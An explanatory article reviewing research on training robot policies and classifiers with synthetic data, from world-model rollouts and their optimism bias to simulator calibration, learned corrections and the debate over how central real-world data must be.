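A standard classifier trained only on images generated by Imagen recognized 69.24% of real test photographs, a record for generated data but less than training on real photographs achieved. Adding the generated images to the real ones improved several types of classifier. The improvement drew on more than ImageNet, because Imagen had already learned from a far larger collection of captioned pictures.

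Later studies have mostly found the same order, with mixtures of real and generated images doing best and generated images alone doing worst. *MorphGen* (2025) generates microscope images of cells. A classifier identifying which of ten treatments a cell had received scored 67.7% after training on real images, 54% after training on generated ones and 71.2% after training on both. In the light-beam study, the best classifier trained on generated images alone reached 88.5%, also below the mixtures.

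The benefit depends on the generator's quality, and average accuracy can hide poor results for particular classes. *Beyond Real Data* (2025) reports that on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a classifier's accuracy rose with the share of generated images when the generator's distribution was close to the real one. However, the generator reproduced some classes better than others, which affected the classifier's accuracy on each. The generator had also learned from photographs that the classifier never received, so part of the benefit may have come indirectly from this extra real data.

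*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) used four current image generators (FLUX.2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, Qwen-Image and HunyuanImage 3.0) to recreate ImageNet photographs of four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear. A classifier could often, though not always, tell the copies from the originals, which suggests that the generators do not cover everything that real photographs contain. Generated images can still be useful for training, as the cell experiment demonstrates. But the researchers warn that if developers choose between versions of a system by testing on generated images alone, it may do badly on real photographs without anyone noticing.

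### How a world model produces data

A world model has to get consequences right as well as appearances. It learns from recordings that pair each observation with the action the robot took, and estimates

P(next observation | recent observations, action).

Most designs compress each image into a small grid of numbers. A second network predicts the next grid from the last few grids and the action, and a decoder turns that grid back into an image. The program then feeds the prediction back in as the newest observation, takes another action and predicts again, producing a sequence called a rollout.

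Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, show how rollouts become training data. For each task, they recorded about 600 episodes of a two-armed robot playing with the objects, which took one person roughly six hours, and fitted a world model to them. A person then steered the robot inside the model with a keyboard or a hand-held device, watching generated video at 15 frames a second. The operator could, for example, put a mug on a plate without any real objects on the table. Saving each frame with its command produced a demonstration in the same format as a real one, which a policy could learn to imitate. A policy can also learn by trial and error inside the model, a use that the survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) covers at length.

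Small errors can build up because each prediction becomes the input to the next. Wang, Syed and colleagues therefore added slight noise to the past frames during training, so the model learned to continue from imperfect input. The video it generated stayed stable for more than ten minutes.

Each type of policy was trained once on 100 generated demonstrations and once on 100 demonstrations from the original environment. The scores below are averages over tasks such as grasping a mug, threading a rope through clips and sweeping up a pile.

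| Policy | Generated demonstrations only | Original demonstrations only |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 87.9% | 90.3% |
| ACT | 76.2% | 73.6% |
| π0.5 | 73.1% | 88.8% |

Wang, Syed and colleagues call the results comparable. That is fair for the first two policies, but π0.5, a large model with prior training on many robot tasks, lost almost 16 points. Each result on the physical robot comes from only ten trials. One of the five tasks took place entirely in a physics simulator, so the right-hand column is partly simulated.

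### 3D World Simulator

A model that predicts flat video can produce contradictory views for a robot's different cameras. *Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation* (Wang, Chou and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping group of researchers, avoids this by predicting the scene in three dimensions. The paper's 3D World Simulator combines the output of five depth-sensing cameras into a cloud of colored points and compresses it into a coarse grid covering a workspace of 52 by 32 by 28 cm. A network predicts the next grid directly, without diffusion. The decoder turns the grid into many small, soft-edged particles, which the program can draw from any camera position. It also predicts readings from touch sensors on the robot's fingertips.

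The researchers recorded about 200 episodes, or two hours, of real robot activity for each task. For three of the tasks, they then collected 100 demonstrations in the model and 100 on the robot, and trained four types of policy on each set.

| Task | What the policy receives | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a plug into a socket | Right wrist camera and touch | The plug is in the socket |
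| Fold a cloth | Front and wrist cameras | The gripper catches the edge, and the overlap score exceeds 0.6 |
| Push a T-shaped block into place | One camera position that the world model never trained on | The overlap score exceeds 0.6 |

The overlap score is the area that two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. Wang, Chou and colleagues report that policies trained only on generated data performed about as well as those trained on real data. On the plug task, where the left hand hides most of the socket, policies trained on generated images and touch did much better than policies trained on real images alone. Success in pushing the block was slightly lower, which the researchers attributed to the harder camera angle.

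They present these results as a chart of averages over the four policies, with no success rates or trial counts in the text, and they don't define how large a difference would still count as comparable. In a separate experiment, they ran 20 trials per policy. With 20 trials, 16 successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 56% to 94%. The experiment therefore shows that generated demonstrations can teach these tasks to a real robot, but it is weaker evidence that they do so equally well.

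The generated data also didn't reduce the amount of recording needed in these experiments. Fitting the model took about 200 real episodes per task, and the generated demonstrations replaced 100. In the earlier study, the figures were 600 and 100. Undirected play may be easier to record than skilled demonstrations, but a world model is worth fitting mainly when people use it to generate many more demonstrations than they recorded, or ones they can't easily record, such as those from the new camera position in the block task.

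The model also works best on cases similar to its training data. The researchers fitted another version to recordings of 198 everyday objects, and its average geometric error rose from 9.6 mm on training objects to 12.1 mm on new ones. On the project's web page, Wang, Chou and colleagues warn that the cloth in the demonstration will look strange if users push the arms to positions outside the training data.

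### When every grasp succeeds

The main objection to learned simulators is that people are selective about what they record. Someone demonstrating a task to a robot starts from a tidy arrangement, performs the task well and usually keeps the recording only if the attempt succeeded. In such data, the object nearly always rises after the gripper closes.

*WALL-SS* (X Square Robot Team, 2026) describes the resulting error. The model learns that closing the gripper attaches the object, so the object moves into the gripper across a visible gap. The fitting procedure does little to correct this. If 990 of 1,000 recorded closures end in a lift, a model that ignores the object's position and always predicts a lift is right 99% of the time. The true rule, that the fingers must touch the object on both sides, fits only ten more recordings.

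The error matters more for training than for watching videos. An operator who closed the gripper two centimetres to the side of a mug would still see the mug lifted, and would save the attempt as a good demonstration. A policy that imitated it would miss the real mug. A policy learning by trial and error inside the model could do even worse, because it would be rewarded for grasps that work only in the model.

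*MiraBench* (2026), a test of robot world models, includes a case in which a real robot reached for a milk carton and failed to lift it. Given the same actions, the world model generated a successful lift with no visual flaw. *MiraBench* calls this error optimism bias.

In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how often a world model predicts success for actions that fail. They took successful demonstrations from LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, and altered the actions in controlled ways, such as loosening the grip, releasing too early or tilting the wrist. They then ran the altered actions in the simulator to see which failed. A world model with extra training on LIBERO's official data predicted success for 80% of 484 failures. It scored a random success above a random failure 49.5% of the time, about what chance would give.

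Not every model trained on successes behaves this way. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) presents Prophet, a world model whose final training on one dataset used only successful demonstrations. It still generated plausible failures, such as an arm stopping short of its target. These are selected examples, so they show that such a model can depict failure but not how reliably it does so.

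### Recording failures on purpose

The X Square Robot Team trained WALL-SS on about a million public robot recordings, the company's own demonstrations, and a separate collection of mistakes and corrections. The team collected the mistakes and corrections in two ways. Sometimes an operator took over as soon as a policy started to go wrong and continued from there. Other times the operator let the mistake happen, moved the robot and objects back to roughly where they had been beforehand, and did the step correctly.

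This second method produces two recordings with nearly the same starting scene and task but different actions and outcomes. The scene can't account for the different outcomes, so the model has to learn from the wrist, the fingers and the timing. The match is approximate because nobody can put a cloth or a half-gripped bottle back exactly as it was. The team also had to adjust its filters to remove corrupted video and faulty sensor data but keep real misses, drops and collisions.

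To test the result, the team ran five versions of a robot policy on six tasks, with 20 matched starting positions per task, once in WALL-SS and once on the real robot. That gave 600 pairs of attempts.

| Real outcome | WALL-SS generated a success | WALL-SS generated a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Success (268 attempts) | 240 | 28 |
| Failure (332 attempts) | 45 | 287 |

The model and the robot agreed in 527 pairs, but WALL-SS still predicted success in 14% of the cases where the robot failed. For grasping, their success rates differed by about one percentage point, so the magnet-like grasp had largely disappeared in this test. For insertion steps, the model's success rate was 12 points too high. It is hard to tell how much the recorded failures contributed, because the team's comparisons removed parts of the model's memory and its later reward-based training, but not the failure data.

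Xu and colleagues isolated the effect of failure data with CureWM, a method that further trains an existing world model on the spoiled demonstrations, including those that succeeded despite the change. Predicted success on the 484 failures fell from 80% to 30%, and to an average of 38% over four repetitions. The chance of ranking a success above a failure rose from 0.495 to 0.743. In a test with a real arm moving a cup, they checked whether each predicted ending looked more like a recorded success or a recorded failure. The predicted endings of 27 of 30 failing attempts looked more like successes after extra training on successes alone, compared with 10 of 30 after training with CureWM.

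The kind of failure made a large difference. With the same successful examples, equal numbers of failures and equal amounts of training, spoiled demonstrations produced a gap of 0.124 between the average scores for successes and failures, while fresh failures collected from a policy's own attempts produced a gap of 0.014. A policy's failures tend to start from situations where no one recorded a success, so a model can associate failure with the situation and learn little about the action. The X Square Robot Team replayed mistakes from a common starting point to avoid this problem.

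A model can also appear to have stopped overpredicting success when it has only become more likely to predict failure in every case. On a LIBERO collection of longer tasks, CureWM's model predicted success for only 2.5% of failures, but it also predicted failure for 99.4% of successes. Even on the tasks where the method worked best, false alarms rose from 31% to 38%. The training may also hurt performance when the same network predicts outcomes and chooses actions. In another set of simulated tasks, brief training on failed grasps cut the network's success at opening drawers from 28 of 30 attempts to 17, although longer training recovered most of the loss.

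*Causal-History Test-Time Scaling for Failure Recovery in Autoregressive World-Action Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes FARE, a system for robots whose world model also picks the actions. FARE leaves the model unchanged. When execution departs from the model's predictions, FARE discards the unreliable part of the model's record of recent events and continues from an earlier point. This improved task success in simulation and on real robots. FARE helps a robot recover during a task, but it doesn't correct the model's predictions of what happens when a gripper closes, so demonstrations generated with that model could still contain grasps that miss.

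## The case for keeping real data at the centre

WALL-SS needed new recordings of missed grasps from real robots. A world model in which every grasp succeeds can't reveal that some grasps fail, however long it runs. Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argues more generally from such limits that a robot's knowledge of the world has to come from the world, so real data should be the foundation of its training, with other data added on top. Levine also co-founded Physical Intelligence, which trains robot policies on large collections of real recordings, so he has a commercial stake in the argument.

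### Rehearsal and new information

Levine made the argument in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*. Patel asked whether very capable AI systems could use simulations to practise skills that nobody has tried, such as building structures in space. Levine replied that simulated experience lets a system rehearse and weigh alternatives but teaches it nothing new about the world. At some point, he said, "information about the world needs to get injected into the system".

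Practice in simulation can still help a great deal, as it did for AlphaZero. The rules of chess already determined the result of every line of play, and the hard part was working out what followed from them. A robot practising in a simulated kitchen can likewise get better at planning its movements there. But if every plate in that kitchen weighs the same, no amount of practice will teach the robot how much real plates vary. The formal version of this limit, from information theory, is that processing a sample can't add information about its source.

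For Levine, the point of rehearsal is to answer counterfactual questions, such as whether a different action would have turned out better. A system can do this by playing out both actions in a learned simulator, or by using a value function, which estimates how well a situation is likely to end without playing it out. Levine thinks the choice of method matters little, since both only process information the system already has.

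A hand-written simulator is a harder case for the argument because it can contain information that the robot lacks. Levine concedes that roboticists have long used simulation to add human knowledge, and that programming the differential equations for a moving arm gives the robot new information. But he adds that the best source of synthetic experience is now probably a strong learned model, which is trained on real data and may capture the fine detail better than a person would.

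That is plausible for the folds of a towel, which appear in plenty of video and which few people could describe. It is less convincing for grasping. The world model that Xu and colleagues tested usually predicted success for actions that failed, whereas an engineer knows what happens when a grip is loose without having to record it.

### What the pilot knows

Patel also asked why simulation doesn't work better for robots, given how much pilots and racing drivers learn from it. Levine answered that pilots in a simulator know they will be tested and then fly a few hundred passengers, so they concentrate on what will carry over to the real aircraft. A model trained on several domains has no such goal and is optimised to do well in each one. Levine compares the model to someone who plays a flying video game to win and later ends up in a real cockpit, where the game helps a little even though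 the player practised the wrong thing.

The usual training objective illustrates the problem. Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining Of Diffusion Policies For Planar Pushing*, train robot policies on mixed data by minimizing

L = α · L_real + (1 − α) · L_sim

Here L_real and L_sim are the policy's average errors on real and simulated demonstrations, and α is the probability of drawing a real example. If a developer pools 50 real demonstrations with 2,000 simulated ones, α is about 0.024, and simulated data gets nearly 98% of the weight. Only α can account for the fact that the robot will work only in the real world. The developer can raise α, but the policy then sees the same 50 demonstrations so often that it may memorize them.

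Patel suggested making real-world performance the objective and letting the system learn which practice in simulation improves it. Levine answered that any such scheme depends on being able to train for the real task, which for now requires real data.

A year later, Levine used the pilot example to make a different point. He told Heater (2026), in *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI*, that a crude flight simulator works because pilots interpret it using their knowledge of the world, much as people can follow a cartoon. The two explanations call for different remedies. A developer can make up for a missing goal by reweighting the data or telling the model which examples are real, but a model that lacks experience needs broad real-world training before a simulator can help much. Levine mainly proposes the second remedy, and he cites language models, which make good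 use of synthetic text because they have already learned from a lot of real text.

### A test with human video

Levine and colleagues at Physical Intelligence and Georgia Tech tested this idea using videos of people as the substitute for robot data (Kareer, Pertsch et al., 2025, *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*). They recorded 14 hours of people doing household tasks with cameras on their heads and, in some versions, their wrists. Software tracked the hands and converted their movements into the form of robot actions. The researchers trained Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model on an even mix of this video and robot data from the most similar task, then tested the robot on something shown only in the human video.

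| Task | Shown only in the human video | Score without the video | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | The home used in the test | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | The home used in the test | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Packing eggs | Sorting them by colour | 57% | 78% |

These gains depended on what the model had learned beforehand. The researchers repeated the experiment with versions whose earlier training covered none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the variety of scenes and tasks in the company's recordings from the same type of robot. With none or a quarter, the human video didn't help. On the dresser task, it didn't help at half either, and may have made the results worse. At three quarters and above, the gains were clear, and earlier training on other types of robot increased them further.

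This is good evidence that a well-trained model gets more out of a substitute, but weaker evidence about simulators. In a video of a person, the objects have their true weight and friction and only the body differs from the robot's, whereas a simulator can model the right body but may get the physics wrong. All the robot data in the earlier training was real, so the experiment can't show whether equally varied simulated data would have prepared the model just as well.

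### Telling substitutes from the real thing

In the essay *Sporks of AGI*, Levine argues that substitutes for real-world robot data become less useful as models improve. Simulation, human video and recordings made with hand-held grippers help only where the model doesn't distinguish them from real data. A more powerful model can detect more differences, so the substitutes help in fewer cases. If a simulator draws mugs without reflections, a weak model may grasp simulated and real mugs in the same way, while a strong one may learn a separate behaviour for each. The developer could prevent the model from detecting the differences, but Levine calls this "lobotomizing" it, since a model that can't make fine distinctions also generalizes less well.

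The human-video experiment fits Levine's claim poorly, because the better model gained more from the substitute data. In the model with little earlier training, the internal representations of human and robot data formed separate clusters. As the variety of that training grew, the clusters moved together and the video helped more. However, the better model had seen more varied data but was no larger, so Levine's claim could still hold for bigger networks.

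A model can also benefit from simulated data while distinguishing it from real data, as Wei and colleagues found with their best policies. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer works best when a policy represents the two as similar but distinguishable.

One reader of the essay replied that simulators might improve as fast as the models do, and so stay hard to distinguish from reality. There is some support for this. In *Seeing Realism from Simulation*, Hui, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a generative video model to turn simulated robot recordings into realistic footage with more varied surroundings and the same actions. Training on this footage improved performance in several simulated tests and on a real robot. However, the video model had to learn from recordings what realistic footage looks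 like, so the method still brings in some real data indirectly.

Making a simulation look more realistic changes only the appearance of the scene. If a simulated mug slides too easily, it will still slide too easily in the realistic version, and the policy will have lost the visual clue that this mug behaves differently from a real one. A simulator that looks real is therefore an advantage only if its physics is right too.

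### Physical laws and designers' assumptions

Several readers connected the essay with the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that methods based on data and computation keep overtaking those based on human expertise. On this view, a simulator is another set of human assumptions that will eventually hold robots back. One reader objected that conservation laws, symmetries, geometry and causal structure are features of reality, and that ignoring them makes a learner less grounded but no more general.

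The objection is right about the laws, but a simulator also contains its author's estimates, such as a mug's friction coefficient and the stiffness of the robot's fingertips. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, explains why these estimates are hard to get right when a robot handles objects. Contacts shift between edges and surfaces, materials deform slightly, and friction depends on microscopic variations in a surface. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, finds simulation notoriously unreliable for such work but good enough for robots that fly, walk or do backflips.

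According to another comment on the essay, every substitute for real data preserves some constraints and loses others. This distinction is more useful than the one between real and artificial data. A simulator may reproduce the motion of a robot's joints correctly but miss unusual cases of friction. A video of a person may show the purpose of a movement but not how a robot's body could perform it. A developer can use each substitute for what it preserves, and use real recordings for whatever none of the substitutes capture.

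### How much real data

A reader who works on language models called the essay's argument close to a tautology, since the best data for learning a task comes from the task itself. The reader was more interested in how much of that data a robot needs, since tennis players can develop most of their skill in drills before moving on to strong opponents. Levine replied that many readers had found the essay obvious, but about half thought it obviously right and the other half obviously wrong. That disagreement suggests the argument is not a tautology. The essay claims that substitutes for real data lose value as models improve, and that they work best as a supplement to training on real data.

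Goldberg compares the amount of robot data with the text and images used to train today's large vision-language models, which a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view. The largest robot dataset reported by August 2025 held about one year of data, collected in a little under a year. At that rate, collecting an equivalent robot dataset would take about 100,000 years. Nobody knows whether robots need that much data, but this gap is why so many researchers look for substitutes.

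In the interview with Heater, Levine called collecting real data an industrial problem, no harder than building a house or a bridge, and said it gets easier once robots do useful work. A million robots running around the clock would record 100,000 years of experience in about five weeks. But people will deploy a million robots only if the robots already work well. Goldberg's solution is to combine learned models with conventional engineering, so that robots can do narrow jobs reliably and collect data as they work. Machines from Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million packages.

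Years of recording are a crude measure, though, because real data can have poor coverage too. A welding robot repeats nearly the same motion all day, and Levine says that some repetitive tasks may teach a model little after the first few hours. Real demonstrations are also limited by what the person steering the robot can do. The RAI Institute, a robotics research organization, points out that simulated demonstrations can show better-than-human performance on difficult tasks.

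### Results that would decide the matter

To test whether substitutes lose value as models improve, researchers could keep the real and simulated data fixed and train increasingly large models, each with and without the simulated data. If Levine is right, the benefit of simulation will shrink as the models grow. Success rates alone could mislead, because a model that succeeds 95% of the time without simulation has little room to improve. A better measure would be how many real demonstrations the simulated data replaces at each model size. If that number holds steady or rises, the essay is wrong on this point.

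Testing the claim that real data should come first requires a different experiment. Researchers could train one model on varied real recordings and another on equally varied simulations, then give both the same small set of data for a new task. If the two did equally well, the human-video result would show the value of variety, and real data would have no special advantage in early training.

The strongest evidence against Levine would be a policy that had never trained on real robot data but handled unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar homes as reliably as one that had. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) states that policies can transfer directly from simulation if the simulation is varied enough and the training large enough. *WCM* (2026), a paper on training robots by trial and error, reports that training on 16,800 simulated samples produced no policy that could do a real pick-and-place task. A policy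 trained on 50 real samples succeeded in 6.9% of its attempts in the simulator. The difference favours Levine, but 6.9% is low, and one failed transfer can't show that a more varied or accurate simulator would fail too.

To find out how much real data is needed, researchers need to plot real-world success against the number of real demonstrations for several amounts of simulated data. If a handful of real demonstrations were enough once the simulated set was large, real data would serve mainly to calibrate and check the simulator. If extra simulation stopped helping at a level that only more real data could raise, Levine would be right that real data belongs at the centre. Wei and colleagues found the same levelling off in the one task they studied, pushing a T-shaped block across a table.

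## The case for combining simulators with learned models

A developer can also combine a simulator's rules with a model fitted to recorded data. The rules provide structure that still holds in conditions nobody has measured, and the fitted model fills in what they leave out. In the thrown-ball example, multiplying the simulator's distances by 0.9 corrects them at every speed. One measured throw is enough to find that factor, whereas the fitted line needed many.

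This view is compatible with Levine's argument that information about the world has to come from the world. It adds that a little real data is more useful when it is needed only to correct a simulator. Developers make these corrections in several ways, from adjusting a few of its parameters to replacing the simulator with a learned copy.

### Calibrating the simulator

Calibration keeps a simulator's equations and changes only their parameters. The developer moves the real system in a way that exposes the simulator's errors, and records the commands and the resulting motion. The simulator then runs the same commands from the same starting state, and a search adjusts the parameters until the simulated motion matches the recorded one.

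Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, do this for walking robots with a method called PACE. They hang the robot in the air and swing all its joints back and forth for 20 to 60 seconds, slowly at first and then faster. Each joint has four unknown parameters: inertia, damping, friction and a constant offset in its angle. One more parameter gives the delay between a command and its effect, so a robot with 12 joints has 49 in total. The search runs 4,096 copies of the simulator at once and repeatedly tries new values near the best ones so far, looking for the set p that minimizes

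ℓ(p) = (1/k) Σ ‖q_real − q_sim(p)‖²

Here q stands for the joint angles, and the sum runs over the k recorded moments. The search takes 10 to 24 hours on one graphics processor. For ANYmal, a four-legged robot weighing about 50 kg, roughly 20 seconds of motion was enough.

This type of search only measures how good each guess is. A differentiable simulator also calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, so the developer can adjust all the parameters at once to reduce the error. In *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation*, Kovalev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues (2026) used such a simulator to model a robot's motor from the motion of its joint, without measuring torque. They cut the recordings into overlapping segments of three time steps, or 6 milliseconds, and restarted the simulator from the measured state at the start of each segment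 to keep small errors from building up. They then tested several models on a separate ten-second recording.

| Model of the motor | Average error in joint angle |
|---|---|
| Neural network trained on torque from a test stand | 14.20 milliradians |
| Three physical parameters, fitted to motion | 8.73 milliradians |
| Neural network with 1,217 parameters, fitted to motion | 7.54 milliradians |
| Learned correction to the motor's commands | 7.17 milliradians |

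The comparison puts the test-stand network at a disadvantage. Its data came only from steady rotation, and the researchers had to limit the load because the shaft kept breaking. The advantage of a differentiable simulator also depended on how many parameters the model had. An evolutionary search reached the same error in about the same time for a model with three parameters, but it would have been impractical for one with 1,217, where the differentiable simulator needed two minutes.

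A close match doesn't prove that the parameters are right. Bjelonic and colleagues show why with the equation for a single joint. Leaving out friction and delay, it is

I·q̈ + d·q̇ = P(q̂ − q) − D·q̇

where I is the inertia, d the damping, q̂ the commanded angle, and P and D the settings of the motor's controller. Doubling I, d, P and D doubles both sides, so the joint moves exactly as before and no recording of this motion can distinguish the two versions. They would behave differently if something pushed the leg, because the same push would have half the effect on the doubled version. PACE avoids the problem by taking P and D as known and fitting only the rest.

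A fitted parameter can also compensate for an error elsewhere in the simulator. In tests on a single motor, PACE estimated the inertia to within 2% to 15% of the calculated value. In a complete robot, the fitted inertia of one hip joint was about four times the value expected from the motor. Bjelonic and colleagues attribute this partly to a design file that underestimated the inertia of the thigh. The simulated leg still moves correctly, but the fitted value doesn't describe the motor alone, so it could be wrong for the same motor on a different leg.

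Calibration can't supply a missing mechanism either. The factor of 0.9 works in the thrown-ball example only because the invented balls lose the same share of their distance at every speed.

### Learning the remaining error

Some errors remain after calibration because the simulator has no parameter for them. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) lists nonlinear friction, contact and the heating of motors among the causes. A developer can fit a model to the remaining error and add its output to the simulator's:

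next state = f(state, action) + g(state, action)

Here f is the simulator, and g is a model trained on the differences between recorded and simulated results. The simulator accounts for most of the motion, so g has less to learn than a full world model.

An influential early case was ANYmal. In *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019), Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues understood the mechanics of the robot's rigid limbs well, but not how its motors and their software turned a command into torque. They recorded the motors on the real robot, trained a neural network to predict the torque, and ran that network inside an ordinary physics simulator, where it replaced one part of the simulator instead of correcting its output. The combination ran about a thousand times faster than real time. A policy trained in it by trial and error worked directly on the robot, which learned,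 among other things, to get up after a fall. The simulator also randomly varied some properties, such as the masses of the limbs (*Reinforcement Learning Applications*, 2019), so the network was not the only protection against errors.

The racing drone Swift, which Kaufmann and colleagues presented in 2023, used corrections in the stricter sense. They trained a policy in simulation, flew it on the real drone, and measured the errors in the drone's estimate of its own position and in the predicted forces on it. They fitted a model to each kind of error, added both models to the simulator, and continued training the policy there. Swift then won 15 of 25 races against three human champions.

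Later methods also correct the command. In ASAP, a 2025 method for humanoid robots, a policy first runs on the real robot. A second network then learns how to alter each command so that the simulated robot moves as the real one did, and the policy trains further in the corrected simulator. Kovalev and colleagues built a simplified version for their motor. It had the lowest error in the table above, but it took 46 minutes to train and was only very slightly more accurate than the network fitted by differentiable simulation.

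Other recent work suggests that good calibration can make a learned component unnecessary. Bjelonic and colleagues compared PACE with the current version of ANYmal's motor network, which the manufacturer had probably trained on far more data. PACE reproduced the robot's movements more closely when the robot was hanging in the air. On the ground, policies trained with the two methods walked equally well. The test in the air somewhat favoured PACE, because part of the network's error was a constant offset of about 5 degrees, and PACE fits such offsets to the particular robot.

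The main weakness of a learned correction is that it is reliable only near the data it was fitted to. Its behavior further away depends on the type of model. Swift's correction for position estimates used Gaussian processes, which in their usual form fade to zero far from the data, leaving the original simulator's output unchanged. Its correction for forces averaged the corrections from the most similar recorded cases, so it keeps applying that average however different the new situation is. A neural network may output almost any correction when the situation is far from its training data.

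Flexible models can also fit noise. When Kovalev and colleagues varied the length of the training segments, the three-parameter model's error stayed between about 8.7 and 9.5 milliradians. The neural network's error was 25.5 milliradians with two-step segments and 7.0 with four-step segments. A developer who tried only one length could have misjudged the network.

### Making simulated images look real

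A simulator can place every object correctly and still produce images that don't look like real photographs. In image translation, a learned model makes each simulated image look more realistic and is supposed to keep its contents the same, so that the simulator's labels stay valid.

Tan, Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Efficient Sim-to-Real Data Augmentation*, applied this to microscopic robots. They wanted a network that could read a robot's tilt from a microscope image, but such robots are expensive to make and hard to hold at a known angle. Their method has four steps:

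1. A simulator draws the robot at a chosen tilt and records the depth of each visible point.
2. A rendering program divides the scene into 40 layers of depth and uses wave optics to calculate how the microscope blurs each layer and surrounds its edges with rings.
3. The researchers pair each rendered image with a real photograph of the robot at the same tilt and depth, using the sharpness of the edges to match the depths.
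4. A generative adversarial network learns to turn the rendered image into the photograph. A penalty on pixel-by-pixel differences keeps its output close to that photograph.

Tan and colleagues measured the results with a similarity score on which 1 means two images are identical. Rendering alone scored 0.639, and rendering followed by the adversarial network scored 0.724, an improvement of 13%. They highlight a larger improvement, 35.6%, but that is relative to an adversarial network that started from a plain drawing and scored 0.534. The larger figure therefore measures how much the physics added to the learned model, which was evidently more than the learning added to the physics.

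A network trained only on the translated images identified the robot's forward tilt in 93.9% of real test images and its sideways tilt in 91.9%. Training on real images gave 98.8% and 97.1%. The tests don't include a network trained on rendered images without translation, so they don't measure how much translation improved accuracy.

The learned step also did worse on tilts that were missing from its training photographs. Tan and colleagues withheld five difficult tilts from the adversarial network, then used it to generate images of them. Accuracy on those tilts fell only from 88.8% to 86.6%, but the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.828 to 0.675. Developers who need translated images because real ones are scarce will often have no photographs of the conditions they want to generate.

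A subtler danger is that the translation alters what the label describes. In *Designing a Hybrid Neural System to Learn Real-world Crack Segmentation* (Jaziri, Fernandez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023), a simulator draws cracks in concrete as random fractals and records their exact outlines as labels. To teach the crack detector to ignore the background, a learned model then gives half of the training images the texture of some other material, by matching the average and spread of each image's features to those of a texture sample. Jaziri and colleagues intend the crack to survive this change, but if the new texture hides a hairline crack, the label marks an invisible crack. If the texture contains dark lines, the image gains apparent cracks with no label.

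Matched photographs, like those of the microscopic robots, reduce this risk because the network is penalized during training for moving an edge. Most simulated scenes have no matching photograph. For these, a developer can check a sample of translated images against their labels by eye, or run a separate detector on each image before and after translation and discard the image if the results differ.

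### Rebuilding real scenes

Calibration usually starts from a scene that someone has already modelled, but some companies now build the whole simulated scene from recordings of a real place. World Labs' *Real-to-sim-to-real (R2S2R) as a scalable engine* (2026) describes a system developed by SceniX, a robotics firm that joined World Labs in July 2026.

The process begins with recordings of the robot, its sensors, the surroundings, the objects and some demonstrations of the task. The system uses these to build a simulation that a robot can act in. Engineers check the simulation by running the same sequence of actions there and in reality, without letting either robot react to what it sees, and comparing how the objects move. They then vary the lighting, clutter, object positions, physical properties and camera angle, and train policies on the resulting scenes.

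World Labs claims that policies trained this way, with no real-world training data, worked directly on several types of robot. It says robots ran for an hour without human help on each of five tasks, which included routing a power cord around a refrigerator and picking single pencils out of a pile. These are the company's claims about its own proprietary system. It doesn't state in the announcement how many objects the robots handled in the hour or how many such runs it attempted.

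The phrase "zero real-world training data" applies to the policy, but the simulation was built from recordings of the real task, including demonstrations. The results therefore support combining the two sources. They are weaker evidence against Levine, because these robots worked on tasks that engineers had recorded and rebuilt beforehand.

The physical properties of objects are the hardest part to rebuild. A camera can capture the shape and colour of a carton but not whether it is full. World Labs acknowledges that weight and friction may be uncertain, and that cables and packaging deform in ways simple models miss. Running matched actions can reveal such errors, but only for the actions tried. Engineers who push a carton slowly across a table learn little about what happens when a robot lifts it by one corner. A rebuilt scene also covers only one place, so engineers still have to decide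 how other places might differ from it.

### Fitting a world model to a simulator

The last method trains a world model on a simulator's output. The simulator already predicts what happens next, but a neural network can run faster, and it is differentiable even when the simulator is not.

Liao, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *SuperMimic*, used such a model to train a humanoid robot to imitate recorded human movements, from walking to flips. Training repeats three steps:

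1. The current policy controls the robot in a physics simulator, with some noise added to its actions. The program stores the results and discards the oldest ones.
2. The world model learns to predict eight time steps ahead. It starts from a stored state and builds on its own predictions, so it learns to cope with its own small errors.
3. The policy practises inside the world model for 32 steps at a time, which corresponds to 0.64 seconds. The program works backwards through these steps to calculate how each change in the policy would have affected the total reward.

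Leaving aside a term for falls, the third step maximizes

J = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ³¹r₃₂ + γ³²V(s₃₂)

Here r is the reward at each step, γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight, and V estimates the reward still to come from the last state, s₃₂. Because of V, the world model only has to be accurate for about half a second, and the policy can still learn that a stumble leads to a fall later.

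After three hours of training on one graphics processor, SuperMimic's policy failed on 25 of 129,514 movements. SONIC, the leading earlier system, trained for seven days on 128 processors and failed on 179. The comparison is uneven because SuperMimic used a faster type of processor and less than half as much motion data, but these differences are far too small to explain why SONIC used several thousand times as much computing time. The benchmark is about as long as SuperMimic's training data, some 264 hours, so it probably measures how well each system learned familiar movements more than how well it handles new ones.

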